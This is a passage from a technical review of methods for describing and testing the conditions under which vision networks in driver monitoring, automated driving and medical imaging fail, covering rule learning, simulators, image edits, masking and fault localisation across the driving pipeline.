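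*F*(*i*) = *D*(*i*) if *D*(*i*) > 1, and *F*(*i*) = 1 − *c*(*i*) otherwise,

where *c*(*i*) is the difference, between 0 and 1, between the image's settings and those of the most similar other image in the set. An image outside the cluster with *D* = 1.4 scores 1.4. An image inside scores at most 1, and less if its settings are unusual. While any of the 25 images lie outside the cluster, PaiR replaces the worst of them. After that, each new image competes with the existing one it most resembles. Without this pressure towards variety, the search might produce only blue-eyed people with their heads turned 45 degrees, even if eye colour has no effect on the network.

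Fahmy and colleagues define *c* as the cosine similarity of the settings, which is highest for identical images. Under this definition, PaiR would reward near-duplicates. But variety reportedly increased during their search, so the program probably uses the cosine distance (1 minus the similarity).

For each of the 25 images, a second search looks in the cluster for a similar image on which the network fails. For each failing image, a third search looks for a close match that the network handles correctly. These passing images may lie outside the cluster, which may not contain any. A rule-learning program called PART then looks for settings that separate the failing images from the passing ones.

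### Learning a rule from ten images

PART first builds a decision tree. Each split divides the images at a threshold on one setting, so that the resulting groups contain mostly failures or mostly successes. PART then turns the largest final group into a rule, discards the tree and repeats the process on the images that the rule doesn't cover. The following values are made up.

| Image | Head turn | Lighting angle | Upward tilt | Network's answer |
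|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64° | 50° | 12° | Wrong |
| 2 | 70° | 48° | 18° | Wrong |
| 3 | 75° | 62° | 15° | Wrong |
| 4 | 82° | 55° | 20° | Wrong |
| 5 | 68° | 70° | 14° | Wrong |
| 6 | 56° | 52° | 13° | Correct |
| 7 | 52° | 66° | 17° | Correct |
| 8 | 72° | 40° | 16° | Correct |
| 9 | 80° | 38° | 19° | Correct |
| 10 | 66° | 42° | 12° | Correct |

The best first split is at a lighting angle of 45°, halfway between 42° and 48°, because all three images below it are correct. Among the other seven, a split at a head turn of 60° separates the five failures from the two successes. The five failures form the largest group, so the first rule is "lighting angle above 45° and head turn above 60°: wrong". Only successes remain, so the last rule is "otherwise: correct".

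PART could not have learned this from the five failing images alone. They share a range of head turns (64° to 82°), lighting angles (48° to 70°) and tilts (12° to 20°), and nothing indicates which of these matters. The passing images cover almost the same tilts, so tilt does not explain the failures. They also determine the thresholds. If images 6 and 7 had shown heads turned by 20° or less, PART would have put the head-turn threshold at 42° or lower. This is why SEDE looks for passing images that closely resemble the failing ones.

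SEDE then adds a range for every setting that PART left out, here a tilt of 12° to 20°. Fahmy and colleagues do this because a shared property can matter even when it does not separate failing images from passing ones. If every failing image in a cluster shows a driver looking up, the most similar passing images probably do too. However, the ten images contain no evidence about other tilts. If the network fails at every tilt and an engineer copies the range into the safety file, the failures will seem rarer than they are.

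The finished expression can be hard to read. PART's rules form an ordered list in which the first matching rule applies, so SEDE has to add to each failure rule the condition that no earlier rule holds. One published example contains ten comparisons of head angles but simplifies to three: the network fails if the head is turned by more than 50.34°, or if it is turned by at least 13.34° and tilted sideways by more than 60°. The decimals reflect where the simulated images happened to lie, so they don't show how precisely the limits are known.

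### How unsafe the described regions were

Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE on two networks for head position and one for facial landmarks, using two IEE simulators. IEE-Faces has 13 settings and takes 20 seconds per image, while the more realistic IEE-Humans has 23 settings and takes 100 seconds. HUDD grouped the photographs on which the networks failed into 31 clusters.

PaiR generated images for 27 of the clusters, compared with 23 for the standard genetic algorithm NSGA-II and 26 for DeepNSGA-II, a variant designed for variety. One more cluster was dropped because SEDE found no failing simulated images for it. The researchers suspect that jewellery caused the failures in that cluster, because the simulator cannot draw any.

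For each of the remaining 26 clusters, the researchers generated 500 new images with settings inside the described region. They compared the network's accuracy on these with its accuracy on random simulated images.

| Network (simulator) | Regions | Accuracy on random images | Lowest in a region | Median | Highest in a region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head position (IEE-Faces) | 7 | 87.0% | 6.2% | 59.8% | 79.8% |
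| Head position (IEE-Humans) | 10 | 85.2% | 34.0% | 50.4% | 66.6% |
| Facial landmarks (IEE-Faces) | 9 | 43.2% | 2.0% | 30.0% | 39.2% |

Accuracy was significantly lower in 25 of the 26 regions. The largest drop was from 87.0% to 6.2%, but most were much smaller. At least one of the published p-values is wrong, because a drop to 30.0% has p = 9 × 10⁻⁸⁸ and a drop to 31.0% from the same starting accuracy has p = 0.0006. These 25 drops are probably still significant, since each region had 500 images.

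The new images are an important safeguard because PART learned from at most 50 images per cluster and could choose among up to 23 settings. However, they test each region as a whole rather than each limit separately. A region defined by "head turned more than 60° and brown eyes" would have low accuracy even if only the head turn mattered. Engineers can check a limit by removing it and generating another 500 images. If accuracy stays equally low, the limit does not belong in the description.

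All of these images were simulated, although the descriptions are supposed to explain failures on photographs. The head-position photographs come from a public dataset that records the angle of each head, so engineers could calculate the failure rate among real photographs within a described range of angles. The researchers tested the head-position networks on 500 photographs of a single person, so this check would not show whether the condition applies to other faces. Retraining on images generated from the regions raised accuracy on the photographs by up to 18 percentage points.

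The three searches took 80 hours with IEE-Faces and 400 hours with IEE-Humans. These are probably times per cluster, because generating 2,500 images for one search takes about 14 hours even with the faster simulator.

### What a black-box version would need

As published, SEDE is not a black-box method. Its clusters come from HUDD, and it also needs a heatmap from inside the network for every simulated image to tell whether the image belongs to a cluster.

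Engineers could replace the clusters with those of a black-box pipeline based on VGG-16 features. The searches would then need a new measure of distance, most obviously the distance between feature vectors. This may work poorly between photographs and simulated heads, because VGG-16 could respond more to the difference in skin texture than to the angle of the head. Then no simulated image would count as part of a cluster of photographs. Engineers could test for this problem beforehand by comparing real and simulated heads at the same angle.

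SEDE also treats a cluster as a ball around its central photograph, but DBSCAN's clusters can be long and curved. A black-box version could instead accept a simulated image if it lies within epsilon of one of the cluster's core points. The search for failing images also uses the network's confidence to move towards cases where the network is unsure. If a supplier's network returns only a class, the search has to use trial and error.

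When the test images are themselves simulated, engineers don't need any of these searches. Fahmy and colleagues note that a rule learner can work directly on the recorded settings. For the simulated heads used to test SAFE, PART could learn from all the failures and successes without access to the network's internals.

### Decision trees and feature maps

In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues had already used decision trees to describe failures in simulated driving. They tested an emergency braking system in scenarios with one car and one pedestrian, varying nine properties, including the weather, the shape of the road and the pedestrian's speed. They counted a scenario as critical if the system detected the pedestrian but the car still hit them at more than 30 km/h.

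Their program alternates between searching for critical scenarios and learning a tree from all the scenarios so far, then concentrates the next search on the tree's critical regions. In one early tree, 21% of 1,200 scenarios were critical. The share was 41% on curves with a radius of 10 to 40 metres. It rose to 51% if the pedestrian also moved at 7.2 km/h or faster, and to 69% if the pedestrian's direction was below 218.6°. The search deliberately collects scenarios close to a collision, so these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary driving.

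Over 24 hours, the critical regions shrank from an average of 17.2% of the possible inputs to 3.5%. The program found 78% more distinct critical scenarios than NSGA-II alone. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on an automated parking system. There the program found 2.7 times as many distinct critical scenarios as NSGA-II alone, but its lead on other measures of search quality mostly disappeared. Two scenarios counted as distinct if they differed in even one input value, so a higher count does not necessarily mean that the program found more conditions.

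Three IEE engineers found the regions understandable and in line with their intuition. In an early version, the team was surprised that the critical regions included no curved roads, and traced this to an error in a sensor output that had labelled some collisions as harmless. A written condition can therefore expose a mistake in the test if someone knows enough to notice that the condition is odd. A scenario counted as critical only if the system had detected the pedestrian, so these regions describe late braking, not perception failures.

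The variables in such a tree have to be settings of the simulator. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) lets people choose the properties instead. For a network that reads handwritten digits, three assessors viewed sample images and proposed boldness, smoothness, discontinuity and rotation. The researchers looked for a formula to measure each property, such as the number of light pixels for boldness. They dropped smoothness because the assessors often disagreed about it, and the best formula for it hardly correlated with their ratings (0.05, compared with 0.90 for discontinuity).

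DeepHyperion divides two such properties into up to 25 steps each to form a map of cells. It alters existing inputs, places the results on the map and calculates the share of failures in each cell. It highlights cells where this share is above 80% and the lower end of its confidence interval is above 65%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a cell where every input fails needs at least eight inputs to be highlighted. One map showed that the network was likely to misread thin digits that leaned to the left.

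The researchers also tested a car that had to stay in its lane. Maps based on the shape of the road, such as the number of turns, showed no region with a high failure rate. A clear region appeared when they mapped how close the car drove to the edge of the lane and how much its steering varied. They conclude that behaviour may be more useful for describing failures. But the failure was leaving the lane, and a car that drives near the edge has almost left it. The description is accurate but of little use as a triggering condition, because it doesn't identify which roads make the car drift.

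### Descriptions in words

Many companies have no simulator that can reproduce their failing photographs, but a language or vision-language model can describe them. In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) define the task as finding sentences that accurately describe the visual conditions in which a network underperforms. They use a CLIP-like model to measure how well a sentence such as "a street in fog" fits each image.

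*HiBug2* distinguishes slice-then-tag methods, which cluster the failures and then describe each cluster, from tag-then-slice methods, which label the images with named properties before grouping them. Gannamaneni and colleagues used the second approach. Labelling first makes the groups easier to interpret, but the number of property combinations grows very quickly.

Konforti and colleagues object that a separate language model has no connection to the logic of the network under analysis, so its descriptions may be inaccurate or biased. This is a serious problem for claims about what the network has learned, but it matters less for a triggering condition. Engineers can check a triggering condition without looking inside the network by collecting new images that match the description and counting the failures, much as Johnson and colleagues did with their students' descriptions.

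The available images limit how reliable such a check can be. *FailureAtlas* (2025), which studies text-to-image models, criticises cluster-and-describe methods for relying on fixed datasets, which make it difficult to isolate the factor behind a failure. The study varies the text prompts directly, for much the same reason that SEDE uses a simulator.

### Chest X-rays and their reports

Medical images often already come with human-written text. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) uses this text to describe the failures of chest X-ray classifiers. The method is black-box and does not need the training data.

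The method uses BioMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, to compute feature vectors for the X-ray, the radiologist's report and the metadata, such as the direction of the view. It joins the vectors and uses an extended version of Domino to find groups with many errors. It then compares the words in each group with those for correctly classified images of the same class:

DS(*t*) = (average weight of word *t* in the error group) − (average weight of *t* among the successes).

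The weight is TF-IDF, which is high for a word that is frequent in one text but rare across the collection. If "tube" has an average weight of 0.20 among the errors and 0.05 among the successes, its score is 0.15. A word that is equally common in both groups scores zero. The method also checks whether the word fits the error images better than the success images.

Liu and colleagues planted three kinds of defect in the training data. A classifier for collapsed lungs learned from images in which medical devices usually appeared with healthy lungs. A classifier for enlarged hearts saw very few side views of patients with the condition. For a third classifier, which detected abnormal findings, they flipped 30% of the positive labels on frontal views. They trained each classifier 100 times. The table shows how many of the ten top-ranked images in a group had the planted property.

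| Information used | Devices | Rare side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Images and metadata | 64% | 76% | 69% |
| Images, reports and metadata | 57% | 74% | 51% |
| Reports | 58% | 74% | 69% |
| Reports and metadata | 55% | 85% | 74% |
| Metadata | 54% | 91% | 36% |
| Baseline: all misclassified images | 47% | 30% | 67% |

Additional text helped most with side views, but the metadata record the view direction, so in that case the method received the answer as an input. With wrong labels, most combinations did no better than the baseline. More than half of the runs using metadata alone produced no usable group.

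The scores are also too high, because the method could return up to five groups per run and the researchers reported the one that best matched the planted property. An auditor who did not know the planted property could not pick that group. The best of five random groups of ten misclassified images would score on average about 65% for devices, 47% for side views and 84% for wrong labels. Only the results for side views are clearly better than this.

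The words were more convincing than the groups. For devices, the highest-scoring words included "tube" and "line", and for side views the top word was "lateral". For wrong labels, the method repeatedly returned "portable", while the baseline produced only "normal". Liu and colleagues explain that "portable" indicates a frontal view, which was the planted property. An engineer without medical knowledge might have investigated the portable X-ray machines instead. The actual defect was the wrong labels in the training data, and even "frontal view" would have described only the input.

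### Irrelevant features and missing parameters

Comparing failures with successes removes words that are common in both, but it does not remove an irrelevant feature that usually accompanies the one causing the failures. In the earlier example, shadows had no effect on the network, but they appear in 65% of the 140 failures and 13% of the 860 successes, a difference of 52 percentage points. Turned heads appear in 71% of the failures and 12% of the successes, a difference of 60 points when calculated from the unrounded percentages.

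The correct feature ranks first by a small margin, and only if the describing model recognises both features equally well. Suppose the model detects every shadow but misses a random quarter of the turned heads. The difference for turned heads then falls to 45 points, and the description becomes "driver's face in shadow". That description would be fluent and true of most of the failing pictures. New pictures that match it would also fail far more often than average, because most of them would again show turned heads.

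A simulator can separate the two, since engineers can move the lamp without moving the head. But the resulting rules can only cover properties that the simulator has a setting for. None of the 13 settings in IEE-Faces controls the mouth, for example. If visible teeth caused a network to fail, SEDE could at best identify the face models that show them. It might also find a combination of lamp and camera positions that produces similar heatmaps, and PART would then turn that combination into a rule with values to two decimal places, even though the teeth caused the failure.

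## Testing a suspected cause by changing the input

An engineer who suspects that shadows make a network misread drivers' heads can take a picture, remove the shadow, leave everything else alone and run the network again. This is an intervention, and it requires no access to the network's internals. Over many pictures, the effect of a condition is

effect = (failure rate when the condition is imposed) − (failure rate when it is removed),

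where both rates refer to the same pictures and everything else stays fixed. Comparing pictures that happen to have the condition with pictures that don't can give a different number.

In the example of turned heads and shadows, that comparison gave a difference of 39 percentage points, because most of the shadows fell on turned heads. Suppose the engineer re-renders the 180 pictures that show both properties. If the engineer removes only the shadow, about half of the pictures still fail, so the shadow has almost no effect. If the engineer instead keeps the shadow and turns the heads forward, the failure rate drops to about 5%, so a turned head raises the failure rate by about 45 points.

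The estimate is fairly precise because it compares the same pictures with and without the shadow. If removing the shadow from 180 pictures corrects 10 wrong answers and makes 8 right ones wrong, accuracy rises by (10 − 8) / 180, or 1.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3.5 to 5.7. Results on the original test set were consistent even with an effect of 20 points.

The engineer should alter all 180 pictures, including the 90 that the network read correctly. If a meaningless edit turns 10% of right answers wrong and 10% of wrong answers right, it will fix 9 of the 90 failures and spoil 9 of the 90 successes, for a net effect of zero. An engineer who edited only the failures would see nine fixes and might attribute them to the missing shadow.

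### Re-rendering a scene

A simulator allows the most exact interventions, because the engineer can load the recorded settings of an image, change one of them and render the scene again. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) is a software library for testing vision models this way on photorealistic simulated scenes. *Fail2Drive* (2026) applies the same idea to whole routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. It pairs each route that has an unfamiliar feature with a route without it, at the same location and with identical traffic.

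Changing one setting can still change several properties of the picture. Turning the head without moving the lamp also moves the shadow, so the engineer must move the lamp to keep the same part of the face dark. The correct label may change too. If the engineer turns the head to face forward, the correct label becomes "straight", and a program that still uses the label "turned right" will count correct answers as failures.

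### Removing objects one at a time

In a street scene, the suspected cause is often an object, which the engineer can delete. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, did this in more than 80,000 scenes from CARLA. They studied PlanT 2.0, a network that plans a car's speed and path from a map and a list of surrounding objects. For each object, they removed it, ran PlanT again and calculated the object's relevance:

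*R* = max(Δ*v* / 2.0 m/s, *d* / 1.5 m),

where Δ*v* is the change in planned speed and *d* is the average distance between the old and new paths. An object whose removal changes the speed by 3 m/s and the path by 0.6 m scores max(1.5, 0.4) = 1.5. The researchers counted objects with a score above 1 as relevant. They chose the two divisors because PlanT's output varies slightly with the order of the objects in the list, and 99% of these variations were below 2.0 m/s and 1.5 m.

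They used this measure to check attention scores, which many researchers read as a sign of what influenced a decision. Attention weights are values inside a network that control how strongly information from one input feeds into the representation of another, so reading them requires white-box access. The researchers ranked the objects by attention score and classified those above the first sharp drop as relevant. The table gives recall (the share of relevant objects that the method found) and precision (the share of its choices that were relevant) for scores summed over the whole network.

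| Scene | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lane, straight | 98.3% | No such scenes | 27.9% |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| One lane, intersection | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Several lanes, intersection | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

The recall figures come from a lenient threshold for the drop and the precision figures from a strict one, so the method cannot achieve both at once. Attention tended to pick the vehicle directly ahead, whether or not that vehicle affected the plan. At one intersection, it picked a car driving away and missed another crossing the planned path.

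The low precision is partly due to the high threshold for relevance. An object that slows the car by 6 km/h falls below the threshold of 2.0 m/s (7.2 km/h), so it counts as a false positive if attention selects it. Removing one object at a time can also miss causes. If two pedestrians cross side by side, the car has to stop for either one, so removing one changes nothing and both seem irrelevant. PlanT receives a list of objects instead of camera images, so objects can be removed exactly, but the study does not cover perception errors.

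Inpainting removes an object from a photograph and fills the gap with plausible background. *What Do They See?* (2026) prefers this to blacking out or blurring the object because the result is closer to the images a network was trained on. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, used inpainting to delete pedestrians from 246 real driving scenes and tested six networks that plan a car's path. They also varied the car's speed, because the car was standing still in most scenes. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. Showing the pedestrian led to a clear avoiding movement in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). Clustering the dangerous cases by the pedestrians' appearance would probably have helped little, since the plans hardly depended on whether a pedestrian was there.

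### Corruptions and metamorphic tests

Some conditions, such as darkness, blur and noise, affect the whole image, and a short formula can imitate them. For a night-style version of each scene, Yang and colleagues changed the brightness *b* of a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to approximately

0.45 × *b*^2.2,

and also reduced the colour saturation and added a blue tint and noise. A medium grey of 0.5 becomes about 0.10. The formula does not add headlights, street lamps or reflections, and the researchers point out that the result is not a real night scene. An engineer who finds an effect this way has shown that the network is sensitive to dark pixels, which is only one part of driving at night.

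Corruptions are often part of metamorphic testing. According to *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), this technique finds bugs by checking whether the outputs for related inputs have the expected relationship. Darkening a picture of a driver should leave the predicted head position unchanged, and mirroring it should swap left and right. The tester therefore doesn't need a correct label for every picture. However, a network that answers "straight" for both a turned head and its mirror image passes the mirroring test even though both answers are wrong.

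The expected relation between the edit and the output must also be true. Yang and colleagues assumed that the night-style edit should not change the planned path, and found that on average it moved every network's plan further than deleting the pedestrian did. This suggests that lighting is a potential triggering condition. But careful drivers slow down in the dark, so part of the change may have been appropriate. Similarly, a network's output can't be expected to stay the same when blur is so strong that nobody could read the picture. An engineer who increases the corruption in steps, as *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) does for single image properties, can see at what level the failures begin and whether a car's camera would ever encounter that level.

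### Edits by generative models

Some changes to an image, such as turning a metal bus into a wooden one, can't be made with a simple formula. For these, engineers can use generative models, which create or alter images according to a written instruction. In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) edited real photographs to test 13 networks that assign every pixel to a class. They scored each network by how much the predicted and true areas overlapped, averaged over the classes.

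| Version of the photographs | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 84.4 |
| Rebuilt by the generative model without a change | 83.2 |
| New colour | 80.5 |
| New weather | 79.6 |
| New style, such as a painting | 76.2 |
| New material | 60.0 |

The rebuilt images are a control. Passing a photograph through the generative model lowers the score by 1.2 points even if nothing else changes, so the effect of a new material is 83.2 − 60.0 = 23.2 points. The control does not cover mistakes the model makes only when it edits an image. Yin and colleagues describe "edits leakage", where changing an object's colour also alters its surroundings. They limited each edit to the object's outline and then excluded pixels on which a separate network did unusually badly or unusually well. This removes artefacts, but it may also remove genuine failures if the new material is difficult for every network. The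 large drop is good evidence that the networks rely on surface texture, but weaker evidence about triggering conditions, because objects such as wooden buses are rare on real roads.

A generative model can also create whole scenes. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) generated 5,453 aerial images from random combinations of scene type, season, weather and vehicles. They tested nine vehicle detectors, training each of three designs on each of three datasets. All nine scored below their own average on urban scenes, and seven did on industrial scenes. Season and weather are unlikely explanations, since the researchers chose them independently of scene type. But asking for a city also produces tall buildings and dense traffic, and the experiment does not show which of these matters. When the researchers added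 real images of the weak scene types to the training data, scores rose in nearly every case. They report these gains on the generated images, which makes them only indirect evidence of a weakness on real ones.

Generative models often fail to make the requested change. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that the best editor it tested replaced the background successfully in 48–79% of images, depending on the dataset. Swapping an accompanying object worked in only 18–27%, and adding or removing a watermark in at most 9%. Failed edits make a cause look weaker than it is. If an accompanying object raises the network's failure rate by 40 percentage points but only a quarter of the edits succeed, the measured effect is about 10 points. Dividing by the edit success rate recovers the 40 points, provided failed edits leave the image unchanged and the successfully edited images are typical of the rest.

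### Artefacts

An edit can change the output for reasons unrelated to the suspected cause. If a patch of badly painted road confuses the network, the engineer will wrongly attribute the change to the missing pedestrian. Yang and colleagues checked for this by pasting similar patches onto empty road, and estimated that artefacts accounted for at most 5–17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian. They also ran an independent detector, which detected the pedestrian in every original image, in 8.5% of images after the pedestrian was removed, and in 89.9% of images edited to look like night.

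Artefacts can also hide an effect, because a network might ignore an inserted object that looks artificial. This is a natural objection to Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, who inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into the path of a moving car in thousands of real scenes. They defined the effect as

effect = (safety of the plan made with the object in view) − (safety of the plan made without it),

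and scored both plans in the scene that contains the object. Of the six driving networks they tested, four reacted so weakly that the share of safe plans hardly rose for pedestrians. In the best result for any network, it rose by 36 points, but 62% of the plans were still unsafe.

Theodoridis and colleagues report that a standard detector found 99.3% of the objects inserted into the front-camera images. The objects were therefore recognisable, but the driving networks may not have recognised them. Their test with unedited photographs is more convincing. They took 308 real images with a nearly stationary vehicle ahead and changed only the speed, which the network received as a separate input, to make a collision imminent. A version of one weakly reacting network from earlier in its training planned safely in just 6.8% of these cases, so artificial-looking objects do not fully explain its weak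 reactions.

### Masks show where, not what

Masking methods hide parts of an image and record how the output changes. LIME divides the image into small regions, hides random combinations of them and fits a linear model that gives each region a weight. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) applies random masks to the whole image and adds them together, weighting each by the network's score for the chosen class. The resulting importance map highlights the parts of the image that are usually visible when the score is high.

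An object detector returns many boxes instead of one class, so Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, extended the method as D-RISE. They generate 5,000 masks from a 16 × 16 grid, in which each cell has a 50% chance of staying visible, and run the detector on every masked image. The weight of a mask is the similarity between the detection under study and the closest detection that remains:

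similarity = (overlap of the boxes) × (similarity of the class scores) × (confidence that the box contains an object).

With values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the weight is 0.68. D-RISE takes 70 to 170 seconds per image, depending on the detector, so 1,580 failing images would take about 31 hours even at the faster speed.

D-RISE can also explain a missed object, because the engineer can enter the box the detector should have returned. For one missed backpack, the map highlighted the straps. The detector had apparently responded to them but lost the object in a later step. In another experiment, the researchers trained a detector on images with a blue dot at the corner of every fire hydrant. When they moved the dot, the detector reported a hydrant on empty background, and the map highlighted the dot.

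A highlighted blue dot is easy to interpret, but most highlighted areas have several properties. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) distinguishes where a model looks from what it perceives there. If the map for a misread head highlights the dark side of the face, the network may have responded to the shadow, the hidden eye or the outline of the cheek. The engineer can use the map to choose the next change to test, such as brightening only that area.

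Masking parts of an image creates an input unlike any in the training set. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a network correctly classifies as "tumor". When irrelevant parts are blacked out, the network's answer changes to "healthy" even though the tumour is still visible. LIME would wrongly treat those parts as evidence of a tumour. The researchers apply a linear correction, *Wz* + *b*, to the network's output scores *z*, fitted so that the answers on masked images match those on the originals. This requires the scores for all classes but no access to the network's internals. The fitting also includes images in which the mask covers the tumour itself, so the correction may sometimes restore an answer that should have changed.

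### Causes that act together

Testing one condition at a time can mislead when conditions interact. In this variation of the head example, the network has trouble only if the head is turned and in shadow:

| Failure rate | Shadow | No shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Head turned | 50% | 5% |
| Head forward | 5% | 5% |

Removing the shadow from the 180 pictures lowers the failure rate by 45 percentage points, and so does turning the heads forward. Both are causes, and fixing either one prevents most of the failures. The two effects add up to 90 points, but the failure rate was never above 50%, so engineers cannot assign each cause a separate share of the failures.

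If either a turned head or a shadow could cause the error on its own, removing just one would change nothing, as with the two pedestrians. Rendering all four combinations reveals both kinds of interaction. For 180 pictures, this means 540 new images, or three hours of simulator time at 20 seconds per image. But ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, so engineers usually have to test only the pairs they have reason to suspect. Panev and colleagues, for example, mainly examined scene types and left interactions with season and weather for later work.

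Some properties cannot change separately. Turning the head far enough also hides an eye, so the measured effect of the turn includes the effect of hiding the eye. This combined effect is enough to describe a triggering condition, because real drivers also hide an eye when they turn that far, but it is not enough to choose between a second camera and more training images. An engineer could cover one eye of a forward-facing head, but the cover would add a new object to the image. Moving the simulated camera around with the head would keep both eyes visible, but it would also change how turned the head looks. If both experiments indicate that the hidden eye causes the error, that explanation is more credible than if only one does.

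### From the simulator to the road

An intervention in a simulator shows what causes failures in the simulator, which may differ from what causes them in real driving. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving. They distinguish false confidence, when a simulator fails to expose a real failure, from false alarms, when a simulated failure does not occur in reality. Only 61 of the studies reported more than one kind of measurement, such as both the sensor images and the behaviour of the car. They note that making the images more realistic does not by itself show that the test results will be correct.

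An engineer who changes an input in a simulator and sees no effect has weak grounds for ruling out the suspected cause. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) compares simulation with a physical robot and reports that simulation predicted 67% of the physical failures. In the same comparison, 28 input changes that looked harmless in simulation made the real robot leave its permitted area. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) say that a simulator can be adequate for testing a car's planning but unsuitable for testing its perception.

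A network can also give the same answer on a real and a simulated image for different reasons. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) compared real street images with synthetic versions from ten image generators. For each image, they searched for a small change in the pixels that would shift the network's output by a set amount, and compared where these changes lay. Neither similar appearance nor similar output reliably indicated that the network had used the same evidence. The search is a white-box method because it requires the network's gradients, and the researchers limit their conclusions to one set of scenes and three networks. Still, a network that misreads a simulated head because of its shadow may misread the photograph for a different reason.

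Engineers with black-box access can check results from edited or simulated inputs by physically repeating the most important interventions. For a driver-monitoring camera, a volunteer can turn their head and hold it still while someone moves the lamp to remove a shadow. If removing the shadow corrects none of 30 failures, it would probably correct fewer than 10% of such failures overall. The 30 failures should come from different people.

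## Locating the fault within the whole system

Engineers who have confirmed that a hidden eye or a shadow makes a network fail still don't know whether the failures put anyone in danger, because the network's output passes through other software before a car or robot acts on it. That software may compensate for the network's error, but it may also cause an accident even when the network's output is correct.

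### From the camera to the brakes

In a typical automated car, a camera takes pictures and a DNN detects the objects in them. A tracker links the detections in successive pictures, a prediction module estimates where each object will go, a planner chooses a path and speed, and a controller operates the steering and brakes. A driver or remote operator may be able to step in.

Suppose such a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps into the road. The DNN misses the pedestrian for 0.6 seconds. The tracker waits another 0.5 seconds for the DNN to detect the pedestrian again, so that the car doesn't brake for every momentary false detection. Prediction and planning take 0.5 seconds and the brakes need 0.4 seconds to respond, so the car starts to slow down after 2.0 seconds. It then needs 13.8 metres to stop, braking at 7 m/s².

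In a simulator, engineers can replace the output of one stage with the true value and rerun the scene. With true detections from the first picture, the delay falls to 1.4 seconds. With true tracks, it falls to 0.9 seconds, because the later stages no longer depend on the DNN or the tracker.

| Distance to pedestrian | Latest time to start braking | System as built (2.0 s) | True detections (1.4 s) | True tracks (0.9 s) |
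|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1.2 s | Hits | Hits | Stops |
| 40 m | 1.9 s | Hits | Stops | Stops |
| 50 m | 2.6 s | Stops | Stops | Stops |

At 50 metres, the DNN makes the same error as at the other distances, but the car stops in time. At 30 metres, the car would hit the pedestrian even if the DNN had made no error. Correcting the detections prevents the accident only at 40 metres.

Even at 40 metres, correcting either the DNN or the tracker would have let the car stop in time. If the tracker had passed on the first detection immediately, the car would have braked after 1.5 seconds and stopped. Engineers who replace the stages in order and finish at the first successful replacement will miss this and tend to blame the earliest stage. To decide which stage is at fault, they also need a specification, such as a limit on how long the DNN may take to detect a pedestrian.

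### Changing the scene, then the settings

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that searches for the cause of a simulated accident both outside and inside the car. The paper counts collisions and unexpected emergency stops as accidents. For each one, the program looks for the "triggering entity", an object in the scene, and the "misconfiguration", a software setting that contributed to the accident.

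In the main example, a car running LAV, an open-source driving system, stops in the middle of a roundabout. One of LAV's networks estimates from a telephoto image the probability that the car must brake, and the car brakes fully if the estimate exceeds 0.1. A red truck ahead looks enough like a red traffic light to raise the estimate to about 0.2.

ROCAS first replays the accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of the vehicles. It then changes the scene but not the software. A genetic algorithm varies the position, speed and type of nearby vehicles, the traffic lights and the weather, and searches for the smallest change that prevents the accident. It prioritizes objects close to and in front of the car. When ROCAS removed the red truck, the car drove through the roundabout.

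After that, ROCAS restores the scene and changes the software settings. If *E*(*C*, *S*) is 1 when settings *C* and scene *S* lead to an accident and 0 otherwise, the two searches look for the smallest changes Δ*S* and Δ*C* such that

*E*(*C*, *S* + Δ*S*) = 0 and *E*(*C* + Δ*C*, *S*) = 0.

The car must also behave almost as it originally did until shortly before the accident. Otherwise the program could prevent every accident by leaving the car parked. In the roundabout, raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 prevented the stop, but raising the maximum speed from 35 to 50 km/h did not.

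The second search is slow because driving systems have so many settings; Baidu's Apollo has 1,114. ROCAS therefore first tries to identify the module where the trouble began by comparing the accident with the accident-free run from the first search. For each module, it calculates the share of message contents that differs between the two runs and records when this share suddenly changes. It then works back from the controller, keeping a link between two modules only if the earlier module's share changed at most three seconds before the later one's.

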